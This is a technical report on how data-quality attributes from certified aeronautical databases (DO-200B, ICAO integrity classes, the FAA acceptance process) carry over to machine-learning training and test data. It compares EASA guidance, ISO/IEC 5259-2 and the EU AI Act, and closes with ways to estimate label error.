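# Data quality for machine learning in safety-critical systems: which attributes carry over from certified databases and which need redefinition

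## Which data-quality attributes do certified systems use, and how are they demonstrated?

In safety-critical engineering, data quality is the confidence that a set of data meets the needs of the function that will use it. An airliner's flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft along its route, reads the positions of runways, radio beacons and waypoints from a stored navigation database. If a coordinate in that database is wrong, correct software will guide the aircraft to the wrong place. Aviation authorities therefore ask for evidence about the data as well as the software. A *certified database* is one that a safety-related system uses and that comes from a process an authority has accepted.

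Machine learning also uses data to determine how a program behaves. A model that finds the runway in a camera image, for instance, learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, so poor examples can make it perform poorly. Developers of such models can use the existing data-quality vocabulary of certified databases, though parts of it don't suit training data well. This vocabulary is most explicit in aviation.

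RTCA, an American standards body, issued *Standards for Processing Aeronautical Data* as DO-200B in June 2015, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issued the equivalent text as ED-76A. EUROCAE (2024) has since published a successor, ED-76B, under the same title. DO-200B characterises aeronautical data by seven attributes: accuracy, resolution, assurance level, traceability, timeliness, completeness and format. The European Union's regulation on air navigation services (2022) uses the same seven to define both data quality and the *data quality requirement* (DQR). A DQR is a stated, checkable demand on data, derived from the function that will use it.

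Other fields use longer lists than aviation does. The *Data Quality Good Practice Guide* (Gregório and Duncan, 2026), written for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, lists nineteen dimensions, fifteen of them from the general standard ISO 25012. An auditor can check most of the items on aviation's list against a written value.

### One runway threshold, seven attributes

A runway threshold is the start of the part of a runway where aircraft may land. A navigation database stores its latitude, longitude and elevation, and links them to an airport and a landing direction. The Tanzania Civil Aviation Authority's *Aeronautical Data Quality Requirements* (2025) lists the quality requirements for such data. It is national guidance that refers to the procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation. The first three rows below use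 its figures.

| Attribute | Meaning | For the position of a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How close the recorded value lies to the true one, at a stated confidence | Within 1 m, at 95% confidence |
| Resolution | The smallest step in which the value is expressed | 1/100 of a second of arc, about 0.3 m on the ground |
| Assurance level | The rigour of checking against corruption, set by how harmful an error would be | The most demanding class, "critical" |
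| Traceability | The ability to follow the value back to its origin through every change | Who measured, sent or altered it, what they did, and when |
| Timeliness | Confidence that the value applies to the period of use | Valid for the current 28-day cycle |
| Completeness | Presence of every required item | An entry for every runway end the airline may use |
| Format | The agreed arrangement of the data | A standard industry record, later packed for one type of equipment |

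The accuracy figure combines a distance with a level of confidence. A surveyor who meets it can show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true runway threshold lies within 1 m of the published point, so about one point in twenty may lie further away. Gregório and Duncan distinguish error, the difference between the measured value and the true one, from uncertainty, which expresses how much confidence the measurement deserves. A surveyor can't calculate the error without knowing the true position, but can estimate the uncertainty because an unbroken chain of calibrations links the instruments to national standards. The requirement therefore assumes that there is a true position, which a better instrument would locate more closely.

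The Tanzania Civil Aviation Authority treats the accuracy requirement for some database entries, such as a beacon's frequency or a waypoint's name, as absolute. Each entry is either correct or incorrect, so a tolerance would make no sense.

Resolution and accuracy are separate attributes, though easily confused, and publishing more digits cannot improve a poor survey. Rounding a coordinate to a hundredth of an arcsecond moves it by at most about 0.15 m, which is small beside the 1 m allowance. Paper charts give the same runway threshold to a whole arcsecond, in steps of about 31 m, which is fine enough for a pilot reading a map but far too coarse to guide a landing. Extra digits can also cause problems. ICAO's *Proposals for amendments to Annex 15* (2012), a letter to member states about its standards for aeronautical information, reports that many states were publishing more digits than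 the rules required. Automated systems then rounded them by different methods, so the value could change on its way to the user.

Unlike the other attributes, timeliness and completeness depend on the airline. A survey accurate to 1 m is equally accurate for every user, but whether a database is complete depends on where the airline flies, and whether it is timely depends on when. In its advisory circular AC 20-153B, *Acceptance of Aeronautical Data Processes and Associated Databases* (2016), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore makes the operator responsible for defining these two requirements or accepting the ones its supplier defines. The circular describes one acceptable way to demonstrate compliance with DO-200B, but a company may propose another.

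All these requirements depend on what the data is used for. The elevation of a runway threshold must be accurate to 0.25 m and belongs to the critical class if the runway serves precision approaches, in which the aircraft follows vertical guidance down to the runway. For a physically identical threshold used for non-precision approaches, 0.5 m is enough and the elevation belongs to the essential class.

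### From the surveyor to the cockpit

The threshold's coordinates pass through several organisations before an aircraft uses them. DO-200B calls this path the aeronautical data chain. The FAA's *Acceptance of Data Processes and Associated Navigation Databases* (2005), the now-superseded first edition of the circular, gives the fullest description of the chain's links.

1. A surveyor measures the threshold, normally on behalf of the airport's owner or operator. Mistakes at this point include survey errors and coordinates attached to the wrong point. A separate specification from EUROCONTROL (2021), the European air traffic management organisation, covers this stage.
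2. The state's aeronautical information service checks the value and publishes it in the Aeronautical Information Publication (AIP), the official record of lasting facts about a country's airports and airspace. Typing errors can enter here.
3. A data service provider gathers the publications of many states and codes them into one electronic file, usually in ARINC 424, the industry's standard layout for navigation records. The provider may misread a state's text or lose something in translation.
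4. The avionics manufacturer runs automated checks, selects the region the customer needs and compresses, or "packs", the data for a particular flight management system. Conversion sometimes produces combinations that the system's software does not expect.
5. The airline loads the packed file into the aircraft.

Requirements move up this chain, in the opposite direction to the data. The avionics manufacturer, for example, specifies what its equipment needs as DQRs for the data provider. Each pair of neighbours agrees on such a set, which gives every organisation a defined input and output and allows an authority to assess them one at a time.

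Under ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 37 to Annex 15* (2013), everyone who originates, transmits or manipulates aeronautical data must record at least the organisation's name, the action, and its date and time. If a pilot later finds that the recorded position of a runway threshold is wrong, investigators can trace the error to the step that introduced it and warn everyone else who received the same value. Electronic data sets must also carry a 32-bit cyclic redundancy check, a number computed from the contents. The recipient computes the number again, and a mismatch shows that the data changed in transit.

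Timeliness depends on a fixed calendar. States introduce planned changes on common dates 28 days apart, and the 2013 text requires electronic data to reach its recipients at least 28 days before the change takes effect. The FAA pointed out in 2005 that if someone discovers an error mid-cycle, the correction may not reach the aircraft's system until the next cycle. A database can therefore meet the timeliness rules while containing a known error.

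*Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) sorts the requirements of DO-200B into three kinds. Data quality requirements (DQRs) describe the data, such as an accuracy of 1 m, a resolution of a hundredth of a second and an integrity level of critical. Data processing requirements govern the work that people and tools do on the data, including written procedures, version control, staff competence, cybersecurity and tool qualification (evidence that a software tool works reliably). Quality management requirements provide for reviews, audits and controls to establish whether the data meets its DQRs and whether staff follow the procedures. For the threshold, a DQR limits the error in the coordinate, a processing requirement determines how the provider converts the state's coordinate into a coded record, and a quality management requirement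 provides for an audit of whether the provider follows that process.

### How the safety assessment sets the assurance level

DO-200B expresses assurance as a *data process assurance level* (DPAL), which represents how much verification and validation an organisation performs while handling the data. Verification means, roughly, checking that a processing step reproduced its input faithfully, and validation means checking that the data meets the DQRs and suits its purpose. Level 1 requires the most verification and validation. Level 3 needs no FAA acceptance, because failing to meet the requirements would not affect safety.

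The DPAL comes from the safety assessment for the aircraft's systems. Designers first work out what would happen if a function misbehaved or stopped. They then allocate the tolerable risk across the architecture, taking account of anything that would catch a wrong value, such as an independent source of guidance. The data's share of that risk becomes its integrity requirement, which determines the DPAL. Where the same data can cause several kinds of failure, the strictest requirement applies. For navigation data, the requirement usually depends on the planned operation. An approach with narrow margins requires higher data integrity than a cruise between distant waypoints.

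This is why similar items can end up in different classes. In the Tanzania Civil Aviation Authority's catalogue, a runway's length is critical, its width essential and its true bearing routine. Obstacle data, such as the position of a mast near an airport, is typically classed as only essential. Approach designers need the mast's correct position when they draw the path, but once the path clears it, later corruption of the mast's record should not endanger an aircraft that keeps to the procedure.

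Files often mix items of different levels. The FAA recommends handling the whole set at the higher level. Otherwise, it requires the supplier to partition the file so that the more critical data is still handled more strictly. Data that meets none of the three levels can be in the same file as Level 4 data, provided users can tell them apart. The airline must decide whether that data is good enough.

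### Why the authority accepts the process

The FAA evaluates the supplier's data quality requirements (DQRs) and data processes, not the coordinates themselves, and issues a Letter of Acceptance if they meet the objectives. A Type 1 letter covers a process that follows requirements agreed between supplier and customer and is not tied to particular equipment. A Type 2 letter also confirms that the data is compatible with named avionics, so it usually goes to the company that makes or integrates them.

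The FAA's stated reason for relying on evidence about the process is the volume of data. The alternative would be to treat each database like an aircraft part or to make the supplier verify a vast number of values. The short update cycle is at least as strong a reason. Checking every value in one edition is much less useful once the next edition arrives 28 days later, whereas evidence about the process still applies to the next edition.

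A database can be updated without a new design approval because its data quality requirements (DQRs) are part of the aircraft's approved design, under configuration control, while the data values are not. The manufacturer demonstrates, through system tests or sampling, that data meeting the DQRs lets the equipment perform its intended function. Each new edition made by the accepted process to the same DQRs can then go into the aircraft. If an airport moves a runway threshold by 200 m, the coordinates change but the 1 m requirement does not, so the airline can load the new file. If the manufacturer wanted to relax the requirement to 5 m, it would have to evaluate that as a design change. Without a letter of acceptance, an update whose failure could affect safety counts as a change to the approved equipment or installation. The FAA does not expect approval at installation to be effective for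 databases that need more than one update a year, and the 28-day cycle produces thirteen updates a year.

After acceptance, the supplier must audit itself against all the objectives at least once a year and report confirmed safety-related errors within 72 hours of learning of them. Each edition must come with a release statement that lists known deviations, such as an approach procedure that the supplier deleted because its source was faulty. Such a deletion makes the data less complete, and the airline must acknowledge it before loading the file. The airline keeps final responsibility for ensuring that the data suits its use.

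The chain starts with trust in a source. Suppliers normally have to validate that incoming data meets the DQRs, but the FAA considers this requirement met when the data comes from a supplier with its own letter, a state's AIP, or another official or authoritative source. European Union law defines an authoritative source as a state authority, or an organisation that the state has formally recognised to originate or publish data that meets the state's DQRs. Data from any other source must be verified and validated by an approved process before delivery.

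The rule avoids a good deal of duplicated work, such as several database companies surveying the same runway. But it assigns responsibility for a value without establishing that the value is correct. The FAA wrote in a 2005 circular that state data frequently contained errors from its origination, and noted that the government assumes responsibility for incorrect data it supplies. The 2016 edition still recommends checking data wherever possible, even when the formal duty has been met. DO-200B leaves the quality of state-originated data to ICAO's standards. According to Picard and colleagues, compliance with DO-200B covers only the processing between origin and use, not the data themselves.

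### Integrity classes, and the error they do not cover

ICAO sorts aeronautical data into three classes by how dangerous it would be to use a corrupted value. Until 2013, its standards also set a maximum probability of corruption for each class.

| Class | Chance that a corrupted value puts the flight at severe risk | Integrity level until 2013 | Example | What procedures must do now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
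| Routine | Very low | 1 × 10⁻³ | Boundary of a flight information region | Avoid corruption during processing |
| Essential | Low | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | En-route radio beacon | Ensure that no stage corrupts the data, with extra processes where needed |
| Critical | High | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | Runway threshold | The same, with extra processes against faults that an analysis of the whole system identifies |

The risk from a data item is roughly the probability that its value is corrupt, multiplied by the probability of catastrophe if it is. The class describes the probability of catastrophe, while the number limited the probability of corruption. That limit had to be tiny for critical data because a corrupt value there has a high probability of causing a catastrophe.

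ICAO deleted the three numbers in Amendment 37, applicable from 14 November 2013, and kept the classes. It explained in its 2012 letter that compliance with numeric values had proved hard to demonstrate. One likely reason is that supporting a figure of 10⁻⁸ with 95 per cent confidence would take a test of about 300 million retrievals with no corruption. For some steps a calculation can replace the test. For example, a 32-bit check misses a random change only about once in four billion times. No comparable calculation exists for the errors a clerk makes when retyping a coordinate. The figures still appear in older material, but they are obsolete. The Tanzanian circular of 2025 describes integrity in terms of probability and assigns no number to any class.

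The numbers limited corruption, and the classes still govern it. ICAO defines integrity as the degree of assurance that a value has not been lost or altered since its origination or last authorised amendment. Integrity therefore covers only what happens after the surveyor has recorded a result. If the surveyor records the threshold 40 m from its true position and every organisation passes on that coordinate unchanged, the record has perfect integrity but fails its accuracy requirement by 39 m. Even a demonstrated corruption probability of 10⁻⁸ would not protect against this error.

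A fault that alters the last digit of the coordinate moves the point by about 0.3 m, so the value loses its integrity but may well stay within its 1 m allowance. The Tanzania Civil Aviation Authority explains that data can lose integrity without losing accuracy, but that nobody can then prove the accuracy without going back to the last point at which the data was known to be sound and verifying it again from there. Certified databases therefore rely on two separate kinds of evidence, a survey to show that the values are true and a controlled process to show that they were copied faithfully, and most of DO-200B concerns the copying.

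### Inputs, labels and datasets in machine learning

Picard and colleagues, who work for companies including Safran, Thales and the French railway SNCF, studied a system that recognises railway signals. Its *input* is a colour camera image with a box around the signal, and its output is an estimate of the signal's state. The system learns what a red light looks like from example images rather than from rules written by a programmer. People attach a *label* to each image, giving the answer for that input, such as "signal is red", and follow written *annotation rules* for doubtful cases. A training program repeatedly runs the model on the images and adjusts its internal numbers to bring its outputs closer to the labels.

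Developers divide the examples into three datasets. They fit the model to the *training set*, use the *validation set* to choose between versions of it, and measure the final version on the *test set*. The test images have to be new to the model, because a model can do well on familiar images by memorising them. (This use of "validation" has little to do with the validation of incoming data in DO-200B.)

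The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the specified range of conditions in which the developer intends the learned component to work. For a signal reader, it might include certain lines, speeds up to a stated limit, daylight and darkness, and moderate rain, but exclude snow-covered signals. The ODD defines what the data has to cover, much as the airline's route network does for a navigation database.

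## How does a machine-learning dataset differ from a certified database, and how have standards responded?

An airline can load a new navigation database every 28 days because the values in it are not part of the aircraft's approved design. But a developer who adds images to a training set and retrains the model gets a different model, which may fail on images that the old one handled correctly. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article that quotes regulators at length, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) would not permit learning during operation. It expects developers to train offline and introduce each new model through a controlled and documented change process. The database practice of approving the requirements once and letting the values change therefore does not carry over directly to training data.

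Picard and colleagues argue that machine-learning datasets differ from conventional ones in four ways:

- Training data shapes behaviour that code would otherwise fix.
- Developers cannot derive the requirements on that data directly from the function.
- No list exists against which to check completeness.
- The dataset may itself be the specification, or part of it.

They still consider DO-200B's general method sound, which is to write down requirements for the data and its processing and then verify them. The four claims vary in strength, and some apply more to certain kinds of model or data than to others.

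### Data that shapes behaviour

Conventional data also affects what a system does. EN 50128, a European standard for railway software, has a chapter on application data, which adapts a general program to a particular installation. Two stations might use the same signalling program with different data describing their tracks, points and signals, so the program allows different train movements at each.

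Under EN 50128, this data must be complete, correct and compatible with the program. For SIL 3 and SIL 4, the two most demanding railway safety integrity levels, the standard highly recommends formal proof, a mathematical demonstration that a property always holds. Picard and colleagues cite a case in which engineers used formal proof to check a description of track equipment. One property they checked was that the graph of track areas was strongly connected, meaning that a route leads from every area to every other.

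So data that shapes behaviour is not new, but in the railway case engineers can still establish some properties by analysing the code alone, whatever data it will later load. They can also work out which train movements a changed entry will affect. Neither is possible with a training set, because training uses all the images to adjust the same internal numbers. Picard and colleagues warn that small biases in the data can have nearly unpredictable consequences.

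Machine learning also makes test coverage less informative. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, compare European and American policy in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Testers of conventional software measure how much of the code their tests have run, since code that never runs may point to a missing test or an unwanted function. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100 per cent coverage while revealing almost nothing.

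Once a neural network's training has finished, its internal numbers no longer change, so the same image put through the same arithmetic gives the same answer. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the outputs as neither random nor unpredictable. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues instead that neural networks violate the assumption that the same input always produces the same output, and *WG-114*, the web page of EUROCAE's working group on AI, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. Both claims are mostly wrong for a trained model. The uncertainty is about whether training has produced the behaviour that the engineers wanted. Conventional software around the model can limit the damage from a wrong output, for example by rejecting one that contradicts another sensor.

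An aircraft carries the whole navigation database, but it normally carries a trained model without its training set. An auditor still has good reason to examine the training data. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it.

### Requirements that do not follow from the function

Picard and colleagues illustrate the conventional case with an airport map. The required accuracy of the aircraft's trajectory and the algorithm that computes the trajectory determine how accurately the map must place runways and taxiways. Suppose an aircraft's position relative to a taxiway must be correct to within 5 m, and its satellite receiver may be wrong by 3 m. If the two errors are independent and combine as the root of the sum of their squares, the map's error may be up to √(5² − 3²) = 4 m. An engineer can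 write 4 m into the data quality requirement (DQR) and justify it with this calculation.

Suppose a model has to find the corners of a runway in camera images to within 5 pixels. How accurately must people label the corners in the training images?

Training on thousands of images averages out much of the annotators' error if their errors scatter randomly in all directions, and the model may be more accurate than a typical label. But if every annotator marks the outer edge of a painted line when the inner edge is correct, the model learns the same shift, and more images labeled the same way will not remove it. The tolerable label error therefore depends on the kind of error, the amount of data, the model and the training method. A developer can investigate it by experiment, but a result for one model may not hold for the next.

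EASA acknowledges the difficulty in the second issue of its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (March 2024). It expects some DQRs for machine learning to be "derived requirements", which in aviation confusingly means requirements that may not be traceable to any higher-level one. EASA wants developers to validate each of these and pass it to the safety assessment, so that assessors consider its effect on the whole system.

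Other demands on the data do follow from the function. A signal reader that must work at night, for example, needs night images. But the function is a much better guide to which conditions the data must cover than to how many images are enough or how many wrong labels are tolerable.

### Completeness without a list

For a certified database, completeness can mean having an entry for every runway and taxiway at every airport in France, which an inspector can check against the official list. Picard and colleagues argue that for machine learning, a statistical criterion based on how developers sample the inputs has to replace strict completeness, because the possible inputs are usually infinite.

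The number of possible digital images is finite, but for colour images of only 100 by 100 pixels, with the usual 256 levels per colour, it has more than 72,000 digits. No dataset could contain more than a tiny fraction of them, so the argument still holds.

Part of the old check also still applies. If the operational design domain (ODD) names certain signal types and weather conditions, an inspector can confirm that each appears in the data. The check misses conditions that nobody named, such as a low sun behind a dirty windscreen. Even for the named conditions, the evidence becomes harder to produce as their number grows, a problem that *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) calls a significant engineering hurdle.

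The problem is much smaller for some models that don't process images. Collins Aerospace has developed a function that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, using a compact neural network in place of a slower conventional algorithm. For such a function, developers can choose as many input values as they like and run the old algorithm to get the correct outputs. EASA calls this kind of learned replacement a "surrogate model" and would accept a test set produced entirely by a high-fidelity model. Completeness then depends largely on spacing the inputs closely enough, and the original algorithm can still serve as a specification.

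### Examples as a specification

Nobody has written a satisfactory rule for deciding from pixels whether a picture shows a red signal. Picard and colleagues say that developers can specify some behaviour only through pairs of inputs and outputs, and that the dataset may then be part or all of the specification.

The claim that a dataset could be the whole specification is hard to defend, because a finite set of examples does not determine the correct output for any other input. If the training set contains red signals only in daylight, a model that recognises red only in daylight fits every example, and so does a model that also works at night. The developer needs something besides the examples to establish that the first model is defective. The operational design domain (ODD), the functional requirements and the annotation rules, all of which people write in words, serve this purpose. EASA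 expects developers to record functional, safety and operational requirements, and to create, refine and review the annotation rules.

A reviewer can use annotation rules to show that an image labelled "signal is green" should be labelled "signal is red". If the dataset were the whole specification, no label could be wrong, because there would be nothing to compare it with.

Because the dataset is part of the specification, an annotator can make a design decision that appears in no design document. For example, if the annotation rules don't cover signals half hidden by a tree, an annotator who labels them as visible is making a design decision. A developer who finds such a case should add it to the annotation rules, where safety engineers can review it as they would any other requirement.

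### Single items and whole sets

An inspector can check six of DO-200B's seven attributes on a single record, such as one runway threshold, but completeness requires looking beyond the individual record. For machine learning, EASA sets objectives for both individual data points and datasets, and much of what it adds to the aviation list concerns datasets. Label accuracy and image origin are attributes of a single item, while completeness and representativeness are attributes of a set. Independence is a relation between sets, so an inspector cannot establish it by examining the test set alone.

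A dataset can be poor even when every item in it is correct. A hundred thousand correctly labelled images from one railway line in summer would do little to prepare a model for snow on other lines.

Improving individual items can harm the dataset as a whole. Suppose a reviewer deletes every image whose label seems doubtful. The average accuracy of the labels rises, but if most of the doubtful images show fog or dusk, the dataset loses examples of the conditions where the model most needs them. EASA wants developers to have a mechanism that keeps the data compliant with its data quality requirements (DQRs) after every transformation, including outlier removal.

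EASA's own headings blur the distinction, though. Its guidance on accuracy covers mistaken labels, which are faults in individual items, and errors from collecting data from a single source, which can occur even when every item is correct. An engineer who finds a requirement for "accuracy" in this guidance has to work out whether it concerns the labels or the make-up of the dataset.

Completeness has a similar double meaning in general data-quality standards. *Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice* (2025) gives a definition that covers both values for all expected attributes and all related entities. A dataset can therefore be incomplete because an image lacks a label (the first sense) or because there are no images of snow (the second). A short script can find every missing label, but only someone who knows the dataset should include snow will notice that it is missing.

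### Training data and test data

EASA applies its main objective on data quality requirements to all training, testing and verification data, although errors in training and test data have different effects. A faulty training set tends to produce a worse model, which a good test set may expose. If the test set itself is faulty, it gives a wrong measurement of the model, and there may be no later step in development that would expose the error.

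Some requirements are easier to derive for the test set because it is used to measure the model, much as a surveyor's equipment is used to measure the position of a runway threshold. If a model must find runway corners to within 5 pixels, reference labels that are wrong by 5 pixels cannot show whether it does. An engineer can derive the label accuracy the test needs from this tolerance, without knowing how the model learns. At least for label accuracy, then, deriving requirements from the function is difficult mainly for training data.

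EASA's guidance treats test data differently from training and validation data. Developers can fill gaps in the collected data by rotating, flipping or cropping existing images, or by generating synthetic ones. For the test set, EASA prefers real data, with synthetic data where appropriate, such as for flight at or beyond the aircraft's operating limits. In safety-related applications, the test set must share no data points with the other two sets. For less critical applications, EASA might accept some overlap. In unsupervised learning, where a model looks for patterns in data without labels, only the test set needs labels.

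A good training set may also be unsuitable as a test set. If damaged signals are rare, a developer might make them far more common in the training set than they are on the railway, so that the model has enough examples to learn from. A test set with the same proportions would give a misleading estimate of how often the model fails in service, unless the developer weighted the results to correct for this.

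### How the lists have changed

EASA's concept paper comes closest to rewriting the aviation list for machine learning. Its objective DA-04 lists the data quality requirements (DQRs) a developer should record, and its "anticipated means of compliance" explicitly starts from ED-76A, the European edition of DO-200B.

ISO/IEC 5259-2, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), starts from general data management instead. It covers measuring data quality for analytics and machine learning in any organisation. Its 23 data quality characteristics include all those in ISO/IEC 25012 except confidentiality, plus nine others.

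Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for the training, validation and test data of high-risk AI systems. *The Five Facets of Data Quality Assessment* (2024) identifies four data quality dimensions in these requirements: representativity, accuracy, completeness and relevancy.

| Attribute | EASA, Issue 2 | ISO/IEC 5259-2 | AI Act, Article 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Kept | Kept | Renamed: free of errors "to the best extent possible" |
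| Resolution | Kept | Renamed: precision is the nearest term | Not named |
| Assurance level | Replaced by integrity, meaning protection from corruption | Not named | Not named; the article covers high-risk systems only |
| Traceability | Kept, with the origin of the data listed separately | Kept, with auditability added | Narrowed to data collection and origin |
| Timeliness | Kept in the means of compliance, absent from the objective | Split into currentness and timeliness | Not named, though updating is one of the preparation steps |
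| Completeness | Kept, but merged with representativeness under relevance in the means of compliance | Kept | Kept, judged by the intended purpose |
| Format | Kept, "when needed" | Not named; portability is the nearest term | Not named |
| Label quality | Added | No separate entry | Added as part of data preparation |
| Representativeness | Added | Added, along with balance and diversity | Added: "sufficiently representative" |
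| Independence | Added in the objective, absent from the means of compliance | Not named; similarity is the nearest term | Not named; the Act defines test data by its use in independent evaluation |
| Relevance | Added | Added | Added |
| Bias | Covered in data management, outside the DQR list | Not named; balance is the nearest term | Added: developers must examine data for it and act on it |

All three lists keep accuracy and completeness and add relevance and representativeness. The additions mostly describe the dataset as a whole, as one would expect when completeness can no longer be checked against an inventory.

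Replacing assurance level with integrity loses part of the original meaning, because a requirement for uncorrupted data does not specify how rigorously the data must be checked. EASA restores some of that meaning in a note, where it anticipates stricter DQRs for components with a higher assurance level.

EASA's two lists also differ from each other. The objective includes independence but omits timeliness, and the means of compliance does the reverse. EASA describes the objective's list as a minimum and has separate guidance on independence, so the difference is probably untidy drafting. Still, a developer who used only one of the lists as a checklist would miss an attribute.

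None of the three sets numerical limits like the 1 m limit for a runway threshold. EASA names the attributes and leaves the values to the developer. This is hard to avoid for training data, since a suitable value depends on the model. Two developers could therefore satisfy DA-04 with very different tolerances for wrong labels, and the authority would have to judge each case on its evidence.

The AI Act also leaves the required level of data quality open. *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (2026) contrasts engineers, who typically pursue the greatest possible precision, with regulations that require data good enough for its context. The Act is similar in this respect to aviation practice, where a database provider has to meet the 1 m requirement and gains nothing by surveying to a millimetre. A practitioner quoted in *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026) described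 having to produce evidence of accuracy checks and bias assessments, and to document how the data was handled. The Act also treats bias as a safety matter. A slide by Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, quotes the clause on biases "likely to affect the health and safety of persons", which would cover a signal reader that fails more often on one type of signal.

The same attribute name may mean different things for a certified database and a machine-learning dataset. *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI in vehicles, industrial equipment and similar systems. One study used "timeliness" for a test of whether the distribution of the data had changed, which has little to do with whether a value is current. Research also appears to have been slow to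 take up the new attributes. Fourteen of the studies dealt with accuracy or noise and ten with completeness, but only five with representativeness and three with label quality.

### Where the documents stand in December 2026

EASA's second issue remains preliminary guidance, but according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA already uses it in individual certification projects through special conditions agreed with the applicant. A proposed third issue, published on 3 June 2026, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation. EASA accepted comments on it until 12 August and still called it "proposed" in a paper for a September conference.

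Binding rules will take longer. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported a three-month consultation. As EASA described it to Halldale, the proposal covers most of what DA-04 added to the aviation list: data that represents operating conditions, independence between datasets, and labelling where necessary. It also covers traceability, quality controls and bias management. EASA plans a second notice to connect these general specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation.

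EASA wrote the proposal in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 10. Article 10's requirements apply to aircraft manufacturers indirectly, through aviation law, which Article 108 of the Act amends for this purpose. The National Law Review (July 2026) reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety legislation.

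ED-324 is the industry standard that should supply more detailed methods. SAE International, an engineering standards body, will publish it in the United States as ARP6983. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation of the seventh draft, describes system-level requirements to guide performance, data quality and process. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the organisations were then aiming to publish in June 2026. In early December 2026, EUROCAE still listed the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December and a working-group meeting on 7 December. It doesn't expect the supporting information and use cases until mid-2027.

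In the United States, the FAA has started with individual applications. Collins Aerospace described its cruising-altitude network, training data and test results to the FAA, and the two agreed on a method of compliance for that function. Other developers can use this as a worked example, though it is an easy case because the function only advises the pilot.

Outside aviation, ISO/IEC 5259-2 has been in force since November 2024. ISO/IEC 5259-3, on managing data quality, became a European standard in May 2025, and ISO/IEC 5259-5, also from 2025, provides a framework for the governing bodies that oversee such work. For road vehicles, Picard and colleagues found in 2020 that the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) gave no specific recommendations on collecting data beyond attention to bias and distortion. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles —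 Safety and artificial intelligence*, which defines a separate life cycle for datasets, with requirements, verification and a safety analysis. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full international standard. In rail, EN 50128 mentioned AI only briefly, for forecasting faults and planning maintenance in the least critical systems. Its successor, EN 50716, appeared in 2023.

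The first aviation rules will exclude the functions whose failure would be most dangerous. Aviation grades equipment by design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The first issue of ED-324 will apply to levels no higher than C, and only to models that learn from labelled data and stop learning before they enter service. EASA will also initially refuse machine learning in items at levels A and B. The railway signal reader that Picard and colleagues used as their example belongs to a system at SIL 4, which they consider roughly equivalent to level A.

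## How is accuracy measured when a correct label exists but may be recorded wrongly?

An example in a training or test set can be inaccurate in its input or in its label. The input to a runway detector is a camera image and any data recorded with it, such as the aircraft's position and the time. Position and time are measurements, so accuracy keeps its classical meaning for them. An engineer can require a position within 1 m at 95 per cent confidence and check the receiver against a better one. The time stamp needs a tolerance too, because on an approach at 70 m/s, a clock that runs 0.1 s late pairs each image with a position 7 m from where the camera took it.

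Accuracy works slightly differently for pixels than for labels, because test images should match what the camera in service records. Blur in a test image does no harm if the camera in service blurs the scene in the same way, and a sharper camera would make the test less realistic. EASA warns that using one camera during design and another in operation introduces bias.

A label such as "signal is red" is either correct or incorrect, with no tolerance, like the name of a waypoint in a navigation database. An engineer can therefore state label accuracy only for a set, as a *label error rate*, the share of labels that are wrong. (A label that marks a position, such as a runway corner in pixels, can also have a tolerance.) This section assumes that each item has one correct label. The rate has no clear meaning for disputed labels, where competent annotators following the same rules still disagree.

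Inaccurate inputs can also produce wrong labels. For example, developers could label runway corners automatically by calculating where their surveyed coordinates should appear in each image, but a late clock would then misplace every label in the same way. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, 2025) sorts 18 types of annotation error from the automotive supply chain. It lists sensor synchronisation errors under completeness, but wrong classes and badly drawn boxes under accuracy, so an engineer investigating misplaced boxes would have to look under both.

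### Re-annotation and planted errors

The most direct way to find wrong labels is to have other people label the same items and compare the results. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) did this for four well-known image collections in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, asking at least 11 people to name the class of each object. Re-annotation on this scale is expensive, and it won't reveal a mistake if the original and new annotators misread the annotation rules in the same way.

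Reviewers who can see a proposed label also tend to accept it. Penquitt and colleagues measured this by comparing answers collected with and without a proposed label. For kitchen objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, showing the label raised its share of the votes by 16.8 percentage points on average. They found no such effect for KITTI, a collection of street scenes used in driving research. Since nobody knows in advance whether a dataset will show the effect, it seems safer to hide the recorded label from reviewers.

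A project manager can estimate how many labelling errors a review misses by planting some beforehand. Suppose the manager changes 60 correct labels, and the reviewers catch 45 of them along with 150 genuine errors. They caught 75 per cent of the planted errors, so the dataset probably had about 150 / 0.75 = 200 genuine ones, of which the review missed about 50.

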